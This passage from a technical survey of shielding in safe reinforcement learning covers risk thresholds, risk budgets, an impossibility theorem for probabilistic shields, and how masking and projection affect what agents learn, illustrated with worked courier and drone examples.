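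Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carries a fairly high risk of hitting a building. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ or $0.05$, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it flew all the way around, which took longest and gave a lower final reward. If the drone must never crash, the zero-risk shield is as strict as it should be, and the detour is needed to meet that requirement. But a designer who would accept a 3% risk and still uses this shield gets a longer flight and a lower reward in exchange for more safety than they need.

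The two shields that allowed some risk led to higher rewards than no shield. As in the Circle task, the unshielded agent must have missed the best policy, since it could have flown the same slightly wider route.

A shield can also be too strict if it estimates an action's risk by assuming the agent will keep behaving as it does now. Suppose a harmless bridge leads to a junction where the courier can take either the ledge or the road. If the courier currently picks between them at random, crossing the bridge leads to a crash 5% of the time, and such a shield might block the bridge. A shield that assumes the safest possible behaviour after the bridge would allow it, since the courier can always take the road. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, criticize an earlier method, Recovery RL, on these grounds. Recovery RL learns its risk estimates from the combined behaviour of the agent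 and the backup policy that corrects it, so the set of allowed actions can be smaller than necessary. Their method trains a separate backup policy to be as safe as possible and checks whether an action would be safe if that policy took over afterwards.

### When the shield changes during training

If the designer doesn't know the environment's probabilities, the shield may have to learn them while the agent trains. Its corrections then change over time, and the simple convergence argument no longer applies.

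*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies this case in five small environments, with 100 training runs for each setting. The shield is given the possible transitions, estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience, and by default recomputes the allowed actions every 1,000 episodes. Before the first update it has no data, so it rates nearly every action as unsafe and allows only those rated close to the safest. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward dropped after the first update because the shield had changed so much that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". The reward recovered as the policy adapted.

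A more lasting problem is that a cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the caution to be unnecessary. A shield based on the worst case within its margin of error treats an action the agent has hardly tried the same as one known to be dangerous. When the agent explored only among allowed actions, it eventually stopped trying new ones once the shield had found one acceptable route, and so it missed better routes in two environments. The paper's remedy is to let the agent's random exploratory actions, 5% of the total, bypass the shield. This gives up some safety during training, which was much of the reason for having a shield.

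One environment shows how much of the lost reward comes from the rule and how much from the shield's incomplete information. The agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
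| Computed from learned probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

Roughly half of the total drop comes with the rule and half with having to learn the probabilities. This split is approximate because any of the three agents may have missed its best policy.

Updating the shield more often doesn't reliably help. In the same environment, updates every 250 episodes led to a final reward of −2.32 and updates every 2,000 episodes led to 12.92, though the second policy was unsafe about twice as often as the default. In another environment, where the agent has to reach distant goals without falling into sinkholes, updates every 500 episodes led to 84.78 and updates every 1,500 led to 54.40.

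Goodall and Belardinelli prove that even when the shield changes during training, Q-learning converges to the best policy under the final restrictions, provided that the shield itself converges. In their method, the set of allowed actions grows as the backup policy gets safer. Whenever the shield blocks an action, the agent's estimate of that action's value moves towards 0, which is the lowest possible value because the theorem assumes that rewards are never negative. A blocked action therefore can't keep a high estimate from earlier in training. Once the shield has settled, learning is much like learning under a fixed one.

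However, the theorem's conditions may be hard to meet. In the version of the method that estimates the environment's probabilities, the safety guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state enough times. A shield that wrongly blocks an action prevents this, which was also the problem with the adaptive shield.

### Does a shield speed up learning?

The convergence results concern the policy the agent eventually learns, not how long learning takes. A shield might help by keeping the agent out of parts of the environment where it has nothing useful to learn. It might also hinder the agent, because experience of unsafe states can help it generalize and a strict shield can keep it from finding good routes.

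Most of the published comparisons favour shields. In the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded and unshielded agents both reached the best policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. Their simulated car also learned faster with a shield. In a second demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the drone has to avoid another drone, which the shield assumes is trying to hit it. The agent reached a similar reward with and without the shield, but needed a fraction of the time with it, presumably because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding the other drone.

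*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports something similar from two small grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In one, the agent slips with probability 0.1 on ground next to lava, and shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high rewards early in training. In the other, an adversary patrols and the shield allows no risk of being caught. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary properly and its reward stayed low throughout training. Here the shield did more than speed up learning, though the unshielded agent might have caught up with more training or a better algorithm.

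Shields can also reduce the data an agent needs when it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't explore. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shielded methods needed smaller datasets to match the performance of unshielded ones. With large datasets the two performed about equally, so in those benchmarks the shield didn't prevent the agent from learning a near-optimal policy.

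The evidence is less consistent for *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shield didn't change the agent's score. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents with even a suboptimal shield learned faster and performed better than an unconstrained agent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the learning algorithms and the rules differed. Based on another experiment, the later paper suggests that a shield speeds up learning when the rule is well aligned with the reward. This may apply to *Seaquest*, since running out of oxygen hurts the score.

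A shield can slow learning when the rule conflicts with the reward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared PPO with and without a shield and found the shielded version slightly slower in most environments and much slower in the two "bridge crossing" environments. The most direct path to the goal in those two is too risky, so the shielded agent had to discover a bridge in one and a way around the lava in the other, while plain PPO took the direct path and converged immediately. The comparison is a little unfair to the shield because plain PPO was solving an easier problem. The shielded agent still finished within 100,000 steps and came close to the maximum reward.

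A shield can speed up learning if it also includes advice about the task. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) let the designer ban both unsafe actions and actions that can never be part of an optimal solution. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, their agent converged in 200 episodes, while an unshielded agent hadn't converged after 500. Safety alone doesn't explain the speed-up, because the shield contains knowledge about how to do the task, and a mistaken ban could remove the best policy. Politowicz et al. also assume that an unsafe action always ends the episode with the lowest possible reward, so the best policy is already safe and a correct shield doesn't remove it.

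Politowicz and colleagues also trained agents under a precomputed shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues describe, and it did worse than their own shield in all three tasks. In the pole task, the rule covered the pole's angle but not the cart's position, which could also end the episode, so the incomplete rule caused part of the failure. In a lane-keeping task, the car stayed on the road but often drifted close to the edge. In the video game *FlappyBird*, the agent took no unsafe actions but never learned to play. Politowicz and colleagues describe the shield as a "crutch" that the agents relied on instead of learning what their actions led to. They partly blame the learning update, which credited the reward for a replacement action to the action the agent had proposed.

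## What can a shield guarantee when some risk is allowed?

A shield can keep the total probability of failure below a chosen limit, but in some environments it then has to interfere with policies that already stay below the limit. An agent can avoid this trade-off by declaring in advance how it will divide the allowed risk among the states it might reach. Standard probabilistic shields use a simpler method that checks the risk of each action separately, which doesn't limit the total.

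### Why absolute safety can be out of reach

An absolute shield does not account for how unlikely a failure is, so it can block nearly everything in a random world. Suppose the courier's brakes fail with probability 0.001 on every trip, whichever route it takes. Any trip can then end in a crash, so the starting state is outside the winning region and no absolute shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators, which seldom fail but may cause a catastrophe when they do. Leaving these failures out of the model understates the risk, but allowing them at any moment makes the shield useless.

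A shield can instead limit the probability of failure, but the designer then has to choose the period the limit covers. The courier with bad brakes has about a 2% chance of crashing within 20 trips and a 63% chance within 1,000. The chance approaches 100% as the trips continue, so no small limit can hold forever. Designers therefore often count only failures within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

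### Threshold shields

Let $m(s)$ be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state $s$, with $m(s) = 1$ if $s$ is itself a failure. The risk of an action is then

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m(s'),$$

the probability of failure if the agent takes $a$ and afterwards acts as safely as possible. A threshold shield allows an action if this number is small enough. The delivery drone's shields compare it with a fixed value, $r(s,a) \leq \varepsilon$, over a limited number of steps.

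Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare it with the risk of the safest action instead. Their $\delta$-shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \leq \min_{a'} r(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. The test is relative because in some states every action is dangerous and a fixed threshold would block them all, whereas a relative test always leaves the safest one available. In the arcade game *Pac-Man* and a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues' shielded agents violated safety less often than unshielded ones and performed better.

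However, the ratio can make the shield too strict or too permissive. The road has no risk, so a $\delta$-shield blocks the ledge for every $\delta$ above 0, even if the designer would accept a 10% chance of a crash. Suppose instead that the safest action carries a risk of 0.1, another carries 0.15, and the limit is 0.1. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows the riskier action because half of 0.15 is less than the safest action's risk, even though taking it once breaks the limit.

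Computing these risks for every state in advance takes a lot of computation. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute them only for the next decision, while the agent is still on its way there. A robot driving down a corridor, for example, doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. This makes shielding possible in larger environments, such as a two-player version of the game *Snake*, but the test still compares each action's risk with that of the safest action.

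### Small risks add up

Suppose the courier makes four deliveries in a row, a crash ends the shift, and the designer accepts a 10% chance of a crash per shift. Any policy that takes the ledge at most once respects this limit. A threshold shield with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows the ledge on the first delivery, because the courier could take the road for the other three. If the courier gets through, the same argument applies to the second delivery, and again to the third and fourth. A courier that always takes the ledge passes every check and crashes with probability

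$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34.$$

The shield calculates each risk from the current state, so it leaves out the risk of any trip that has already gone well. But the limit applies to the risk of the whole shift, measured from the start.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a very similar example and accepts the result. It considers a stricter shield that allows the risky action only if the agent hasn't taken it before, but objects that such schemes are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, because they restrict an agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Banning the risky action entirely is another option, but in general this can leave states with no allowed action even though safe policies exist. The objection to counting past risks is reasonable if the designer cares only about future risk. But if the requirement is that at most one shift in ten ends in a crash,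 the shield has to count the risks the agent has already taken.

A simple way to keep count is to fix a risk allowance for each step in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the allowances $\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1, \ldots$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the shielded agent fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. But the designer has to guess when the agent will need the risk. With four equal allowances of 0.025, the agent can never use the ledge, while with allowances of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, it can use the ledge only on the first delivery.

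### The impossibility theorem

A better accounting method can't remove this difficulty altogether. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define a shield very broadly. At each step it receives the history so far and the probabilities with which the agent proposes to act, and it returns the probabilities that the agent will actually use. The history includes the states, the actions and the probabilities behind earlier choices. Heck and colleagues then ask for two properties:

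- Whatever policy the agent brings, the shielded version fails with probability at most $\nu$.
- If a policy already fails with probability at most $\nu$, the shield never changes it.

When $\nu = 0$, the classical absolute shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

In their example, a coin toss sends the agent left or right. On each side, one action is harmless and the other is certain to be fatal. The probability of failure may be at most $\nu = 0.5$. An agent that takes the fatal action only on the left, or only on the right, fails with probability 0.5 and is therefore safe by this standard. An agent that takes it on both sides always fails.

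Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent proposes the fatal action. Its policy might still be safe, because it might have been careful on the right, so a shield that never changes a safe policy has to allow the action. By the same argument, the shield has to allow the fatal action on the right. It therefore can't stop an agent that takes the fatal action on both sides, and that agent fails with probability 1.

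The shield observes only one branch in each run, but the probability of failure depends on both. More computing power or a better model wouldn't help, because neither would show what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. For limits other than 0.5, the proof adds a random step at the start, chosen so that the overall limit holds if and only if the agent fails at most half the time at the coin toss.

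The theorem doesn't cover every environment. For example, when the courier makes a single delivery, there are no other branches to account for, so a shield that is given the proposed probabilities can calculate the total risk and allow exactly the safe policies.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since one of the two properties has to give way, Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep one in full and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it didn't visit. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the path,

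$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(r(s_k,d_k) - m(s_k)\big),$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $d_k$ is the agent's choice there, and $r(s_k,d_k)$ is the average risk of that choice. The shield intervenes when the total would exceed $\nu - m(s_0)$, the difference between the limit and the lowest possible risk at the start.

This works well over the four deliveries. The first trip along the ledge adds 0.1. A second would add $0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.09$ and take the total over the limit of 0.1, so the shield blocks it. The shield fails at the coin toss because the fatal action adds only 0.5 on either side, so it is allowed on both. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along each single path could belong to a safe policy.

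The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about unvisited branches. At the coin toss, it allows neither fatal action, since the agent might already be using up the whole limit on the other side. Over the four deliveries, it allows the ledge only on the last, after three trips by road, because until then the worst continuation would exceed the limit. This shield always keeps the risk within $\nu$. Its guarantee against interference is weak because it covers only choices that no unsafe policy could have made.

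Between these two are the saturated shields. A saturated shield is safe, and no safe shield could allow everything it allows and one more policy besides. For the coin toss there is one for every number $p$ between 0 and 1. It lets the agent take the fatal action with probability at most $p$ on the left and at most $1-p$ on the right, so the total risk never exceeds

$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5.$$

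Which $p$ is best depends on where the risky action earns more, and a shield that ignores rewards has no way to tell.

Saturated shields exist for every environment, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and provides no algorithm. Heck and colleagues therefore approximate one from examples. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's histories and proposed choices. They add each choice to the allowed set if even the riskiest policy the enlarged set permits stays within the risk limit. The order matters, because an unimportant choice early in the log can use up risk that would have allowed a more useful one later.

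The same procedure can run while the agent acts. The shield then blocks a new choice the first time and, if it is safe, allows it from the next episode on. A shield that allowed it immediately would bring back the original problem. At the coin toss, it would approve the fatal action whichever side came up, so every episode could end in failure.

### How the shields compare

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a corridor with a pit, a battery-management problem and two drone-delivery problems. In each, they used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent and an agent that acts at random. The table shows the greedy agent's results on the two drone-delivery problems with a limit of 0.2.

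| Shield | Failure probability, smaller world | Actions allowed, smaller world | Failure probability, larger world | Actions allowed, larger world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Absolute | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 16.0% |
| Threshold, by ratio | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 16.0% |
| Threshold, by difference | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 96.7% |
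| Pessimistic | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.200 | 74.3% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.197 | 73.3% |

The pessimistic shield was as strict as the absolute one, and the optimistic shield exceeded the risk limit in both worlds. The shields built from examples stayed within the limit and allowed several times as many actions as the absolute shield. A threshold on the difference in risk was unpredictable, blocking nothing and exceeding the limit in the smaller world. In the larger world it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than any shield with a guarantee, so a designer who can measure the total risk afterwards might reasonably prefer it there.

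The figures for the optimistic shield and the shield built while running come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can understate the long-run risk. In the battery problem, the unshielded greedy agent fails with probability 0.479, but the simulations gave only about 0.16 under an optimistic shield that blocked nothing. The proof for the shield built while running doesn't depend on these simulations.

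The experiments also measured how many actions the shields allowed, not how much reward the agents earned, and the agents didn't learn during the tests. A learning agent keeps changing its probabilities, so it would probably keep making choices that the shield hadn't yet approved. The random agent had a similar problem. In the smaller drone world it seldom repeated a long history, and the shield built from its log allowed 72.2% of its actions, the same as the absolute shield. A simpler version that uses only the present state allowed 81.2%. For the greedy agent, the simpler version allowed fewer actions than the history-based one, 23.9% against 65.6%.

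Speed was less of an obstacle, since even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

### Letting the agent declare its risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* asks more of the agent. Each state comes with a risk budget $q$, the probability of failure that the agent may still spend from there. The budget starts at the limit $p$ for the whole task. At every step, the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action and also declares a budget $\alpha(s')$ for each state $s'$ it might reach next. The shield accepts this if

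$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \leq q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \geq m(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The left inequality keeps the average risk the agent assigns to next states within its current budget. Each next state must also receive at least the risk it unavoidably carries, which is the inequality on the right. A failure state has $m = 1$, so it always requires a budget of 1, which is how a dangerous action uses up the budget.

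In the ledge example with a 5% crash limit, the courier starts with $q = 0.05$. It has to declare a budget of 1 for "crashed" and can declare 0 for "delivered". If it takes the ledge with probability $x$, the inequality becomes $0.1x \leq 0.05$, so $x$ can be at most one half. The best policy under the limit is therefore to toss a coin between the two routes, which earns

$$0.5 \cdot 9 + 0.5 \cdot 8 = 8.5.$$

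A shield that only allows or forbids single actions can't achieve this. The courier earns 8 if the shield forbids the ledge, but if the shield allows it, the courier can take it every time and crash on 10% of deliveries. The 5% is an average over the coin toss. A delivery that takes the ledge still carries the full 10% risk, which may be unacceptable if the limit is meant to protect each trip.

The budget also handles a series of risks. With a limit of 0.1 for the four deliveries, taking the ledge first uses $0.1 \cdot 1$ and leaves no budget for the state after a successful trip. The courier then has to take the road for the remaining deliveries. With a limit of 0.19, it can declare a budget of 0.1 for that state, since $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.19$, and take the ledge once more. The budget lets the agent learn when the risk is worth taking, which a fixed allowance for each step does not.

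In practice, the agent trains in an enlarged environment whose states include the budget. Each action in this environment consists of the declared budgets and a probabilistic mixture of at most two real actions. A deterministic policy in the enlarged environment can therefore choose randomly between two actions in the real one. Any ordinary learning algorithm can be used for the training.

The paper proves that, in the enlarged environment, every policy that depends only on the current state and budget fails with probability at most $p$, both during and after training. This holds because the average budget never rises above $p$ and every failed run has a budget of 1, so the share of failed runs can't exceed $p$, however long the agent continues.

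The shield needs the safety-relevant transition probabilities to compute $m$. The usual iterative method approaches $m$ from below, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. The paper therefore uses algorithms that also give an upper bound. If $m$ is exact, the best policy in the enlarged environment has the same return as the best safe policy in the original one. If the shield uses an upper bound instead, the return approaches that value as the bound improves, provided that some policy fails with a probability strictly below $p$.

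### Why this doesn't contradict the theorem

In a later paper on the same idea, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' impossibility proof, which seems to rule out such a shield, because the shields in the two papers receive different information.

The agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must declare budgets for left and right before the coin lands. If it plans to take the fatal action only on the left, it declares 1 and 0, which average 0.5. For the opposite plan, it declares 0 and 1. An agent that is reckless on both sides would need 1 and 1, which the shield rejects. When the agent reaches the left side, its budget therefore reflects how much risk it has reserved for the right. In Heck and colleagues' definition, the careful and the reckless agent give the shield identical inputs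 on the left, because the history records only past states, actions and probabilities.

The papers also differ in what they mean by leaving a safe policy alone. For Heck and colleagues, a designer can put the shield in front of any existing agent, and the shield never changes a safe agent's actions. With risk budgets, every safe policy has a counterpart that takes the same actions, but the counterpart must also declare suitable budgets, such as its true probability of failure from each state. An existing agent that proposes only actions can't do this, and an agent that declares its budgets badly may lose safe options.

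If the designer chose the budgets by a fixed rule, the result would be an ordinary shield and the theorem would apply. For example, a fixed split of $p$ for the left and $1-p$ for the right gives the saturated shield described above. The risk-budget agent can instead learn which split earns the most reward.

### What risk budgets achieved in tests

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also compares its shielded PPO agent with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that try to learn the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian uses a growing penalty, much as Zhang and colleagues' method does. The tests included the two bridge-crossing worlds with lava (1% limit), grid worlds with bombs (5% limit), and a version of *Pac-Man* (1% limit) with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states.

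In another test, safety and reward conflict directly. The agent manages a buffer for streaming media and loses reward whenever the buffer runs empty, but the probability that it chooses the fast download rate in more than half of the steps must be at most 0.1%.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the bomb worlds it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward, and in the streaming task it improved, but outages still occurred. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraints, but neither optimised the reward in all the environments.

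Because such small limits may be especially hard for these two methods, the paper also reports runs with a limit of 50%. With that limit, CPO roughly reached the best policy in the streaming task and the simplest bomb world, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not reach it in either. In the harder bomb world and both lava worlds, neither method converged within a million steps.

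The comparison favours the shield because its designer supplies the probabilities that matter for safety, while the other two methods have to learn about danger by encountering it. The bomb and lava worlds also allow nearly full reward at very low risk, so they don't test the case in which allowing more risk raises the return, as it does for the courier.

Later work relaxes the requirement for a known model. *ProSh* (2025) keeps the budgets but learns the minimum risk from experience, which weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on the error in that estimate.

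## What does an agent learn while a shield corrects it?

An agent that trains under a shield usually learns to do well with the shield in place, but it may learn little or nothing about the rule. What it learns depends mainly on how the training algorithm treats an action that the shield replaces. The algorithm may leave that action's value untouched, make the action look as good as its replacement, or teach the agent to avoid it. The choice makes no difference to safety while the shield is on, but it matters a great deal if someone removes the shield.

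### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose the courier proposes the ledge, a post-shield sends it along the road instead, and the courier receives a reward of 8. An algorithm that estimates Q-values needs a rule for which action to credit with this reward.

The simplest answer is to count it only for the executed action, the road. The road's value then approaches 8, while the ledge keeps its initial value because the courier never takes it. If that initial value is 0, the courier soon prefers the road. But designers sometimes start all values high to encourage exploration. If they started at 20, the courier would propose the ledge on every delivery, and the shield would correct it every time. A pre-shield has the same effect on the values, since it never lets the courier choose the ledge.

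Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the proposed action as well as its replacement. One gives both actions the same reward. Both routes then have a value of 8, as in Oh and colleagues' filtered environment. Without the shield, a courier that breaks ties at random would crash on 5% of its deliveries. Politowicz and colleagues partly blamed this kind of update for their agents' reliance on the shield.

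The other way is to give the agent a negative reward for the action it proposed. If that reward is −1, the courier learns to prefer the road without ever crashing.

| What the algorithm updates | Value of the ledge | Value of the road | Choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the executed action | Its initial value | 8 | Depends on the initial value |
| Also the proposal, with the replacement's reward | 8 | 8 | Either route |
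| Also the proposal, with a punishment of −1 | −1 | 8 | The road |

Punishment looks like the best choice for an agent that may later have to manage without its shield. But the final policy may still include unsafe actions, because the agent learns from a punishment only in states where it has proposed the unsafe action. Having the agent submit a ranked list helps a little, because one step can then punish every unsafe action at the top of the list. The punishment also has to be large enough for the task. If all the courier's rewards were 20 lower, the road would be worth −12, and a ledge with a punishment of −1 would look much better.

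### Which actions belong in the maximum?

In a task with several steps, the leftover value of a blocked action can also distort earlier decisions. Q-learning moves the value of each executed action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the maximum includes actions that the shield blocks there, the agent plans for something it will never get to do.

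Suppose the courier starts at a depot. It can cross a harmless bridge to a junction, where it chooses between the ledge and the road as before, or it can accept a nearby job that always pays 8.5. There is no discounting, every value starts at 10, and the algorithm updates only executed actions. The road's value falls to 8, but the ledge's value stays at 10, so crossing the bridge also appears to be worth 10. The courier therefore crosses the bridge every day and earns 8 instead of 8.5. Knowing the ledge's true value of 9 wouldn't help, because that is also more than 8.5.

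The remedy is to take the maximum over the allowed actions only:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \nabla(s')} Q(s',a').$$

Crossing the bridge is then worth 8, and the courier takes the nearby job. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove more generally, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, that if the Q-values are correct for all safe actions, an agent that picks the best safe action in every state follows the best safe policy. They stress that the learning update must also be restricted to safe actions. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually taken, needs no extra restriction because that action is always safe.

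Crediting the proposed action with the replacement action's reward also solves the problem, because the ledge's value at the junction then falls to 8 by itself. Goodall and Belardinelli's method, which lowers the values of blocked actions, has a similar effect.

### What masking does to a policy's gradient

PPO and similar algorithms adjust the policy directly. The network computes a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $l_1, l_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

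$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

After the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a return $G$, the simplest update changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction of $G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This makes the action more likely if the return was positive.

A pre-shield for such an agent usually works by masking. It replaces the logit of each blocked action with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$, so that the action's probability is practically zero. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions, equal logits and a return of 1. Without a mask, each action has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first action, the gradient for the four logits is

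$$(0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25).$$

If a mask blocks the third action, the other three have a probability of one third each, and the gradient becomes

$$(0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33).$$

Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with the mask applied is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking does not bias the learning. But because the blocked action's logit gets a gradient of 0, the agent learns nothing about that action in that state.

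The courier learns even less, because the mask leaves only the road, with a probability of 1, so the gradient is 0 for both logits. However many parcels the courier delivers, its preference between the two routes doesn't change. If it started with equal logits, it would take the ledge half the time once someone removed the mask.

Some implementations are "naive", meaning the agent samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. With equal logits, each safe delivery then changes the road's logit in proportion to $+0.5 \cdot 8$ and the ledge's in proportion to $-0.5 \cdot 8$, so the courier learns to prefer the road. But this is the wrong gradient for the policy the courier follows. With negative returns, the same update would push the courier towards the ledge.

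Huang and Ontañón compared these methods in µRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, where PPO agents had to harvest resources. The masks ruled out map squares that held no unit the agent could command or attack. The table shows average returns over four runs. The penalty column gives the best result from four penalties between 0 and −1 per invalid action.

| Map size | Correct mask | Naive mask | Penalty, no mask | Mask removed after training |
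|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties failed on the larger maps because almost every random action there is invalid. On the largest map, a random choice of unit is valid about 0.3% of the time. Most penalized agents learned to avoid invalid actions but hardly ever harvested anything. Naive masking did best on the smallest map, but its policy changed abruptly between updates. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

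The agents whose mask was removed after training still harvested resources, but on the three larger maps they chose an invalid unit well over a hundred times per episode of at most 200 steps. An invalid order in this game only wastes a turn, so these mistakes were tolerable, but they would not be for a courier that has to stay off the ledge.

Training without a mask has its own drawback. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that when a network learns to avoid an invalid action in the states it visits, the same updates can make that action exponentially less likely in states it hasn't visited, where the action may be valid. This happens because the network uses the same internal features for many states. A courier that learned from crashes to avoid one ledge might also start to avoid safe paths that look like it. Masking prevents this because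 the blocked action gets no gradient, but for the same reason the agent learns nothing about the danger.

### When many proposals lead to the same action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes masking from two ways of changing an action after the agent proposes it. Replacement substitutes some safe action, and projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Projection suits continuous actions, such as a speed or steering angle.

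The closest safe action isn't always the best one. Suppose a car chooses a speed $x$ and a steering correction $y$, and the cost of its choice is

$$c(x,y) = (x-2)^2 + (x-2)\,y + y^2.$$

The lowest-cost action is $(2, 0)$. If the shield limits the speed to 1, projection changes this to $(1, 0)$, which has a cost of 1. But a slower car should also steer differently, and $(1, 0.5)$ has a cost of 0.75. An agent that learns its policy as if there were no shield, and then relies on projection, misses this action.

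Gros and colleagues show how a policy gradient can find it. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that proposes actions and $\pi_\theta^{\perp}$ is the policy after projection, then

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta^{\perp}(s) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, M(s),$$

where the matrix $M$ removes the directions in which the shield prevents any change. For the car, $M$ deletes the speed component and keeps the steering component. The agent therefore adjusts its steering to 0.5 and goes on proposing a speed of 2. The executed action is now the best safe one, but the proposal is still unsafe. Without the correction, the update would keep raising the proposed speed, although this has no effect on the car.

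A worse problem arises when the best action lies well within the limit. Suppose the best speed is 0.5 and the untrained policy proposes 3. The shield reduces this to 1, as it would a proposal of 2 or 4. Small changes to the proposed speed don't change the final speed, so the gradient is 0 and the agent has no signal to slow down. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The courier's shield is an extreme case, since both proposals lead to the road.

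How much harm this does depends on where the designer puts the shield. If the shield is part of the environment, a second network, the critic, has to learn the value of each proposal from experience. A perfect critic would assign the same value to every speed above 1 and provide no gradient, but a real critic's errors may leave enough slope to start changing the agent's proposals. If the shield is part of the policy network, the gradient for those speeds is 0 however accurate the critic is.

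Markgraf and colleagues compared treating the shield as part of the environment with putting it inside the policy. They tested both designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, treating the shield as part of the environment worked about equally well on the pendulum and clearly better on the other three tasks. Some runs with the shield inside the policy didn't converge. The researchers also proved that both designs lead to identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which learn a stochastic policy and estimate only the values of states.

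Treating the shield as part of the environment doesn't always work either. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning can still stop altogether if the shield maps much of the action range to the same executed action early in training. With this aliasing, the critic learns a value that doesn't depend on the action.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, often

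$$w\,\lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2,$$

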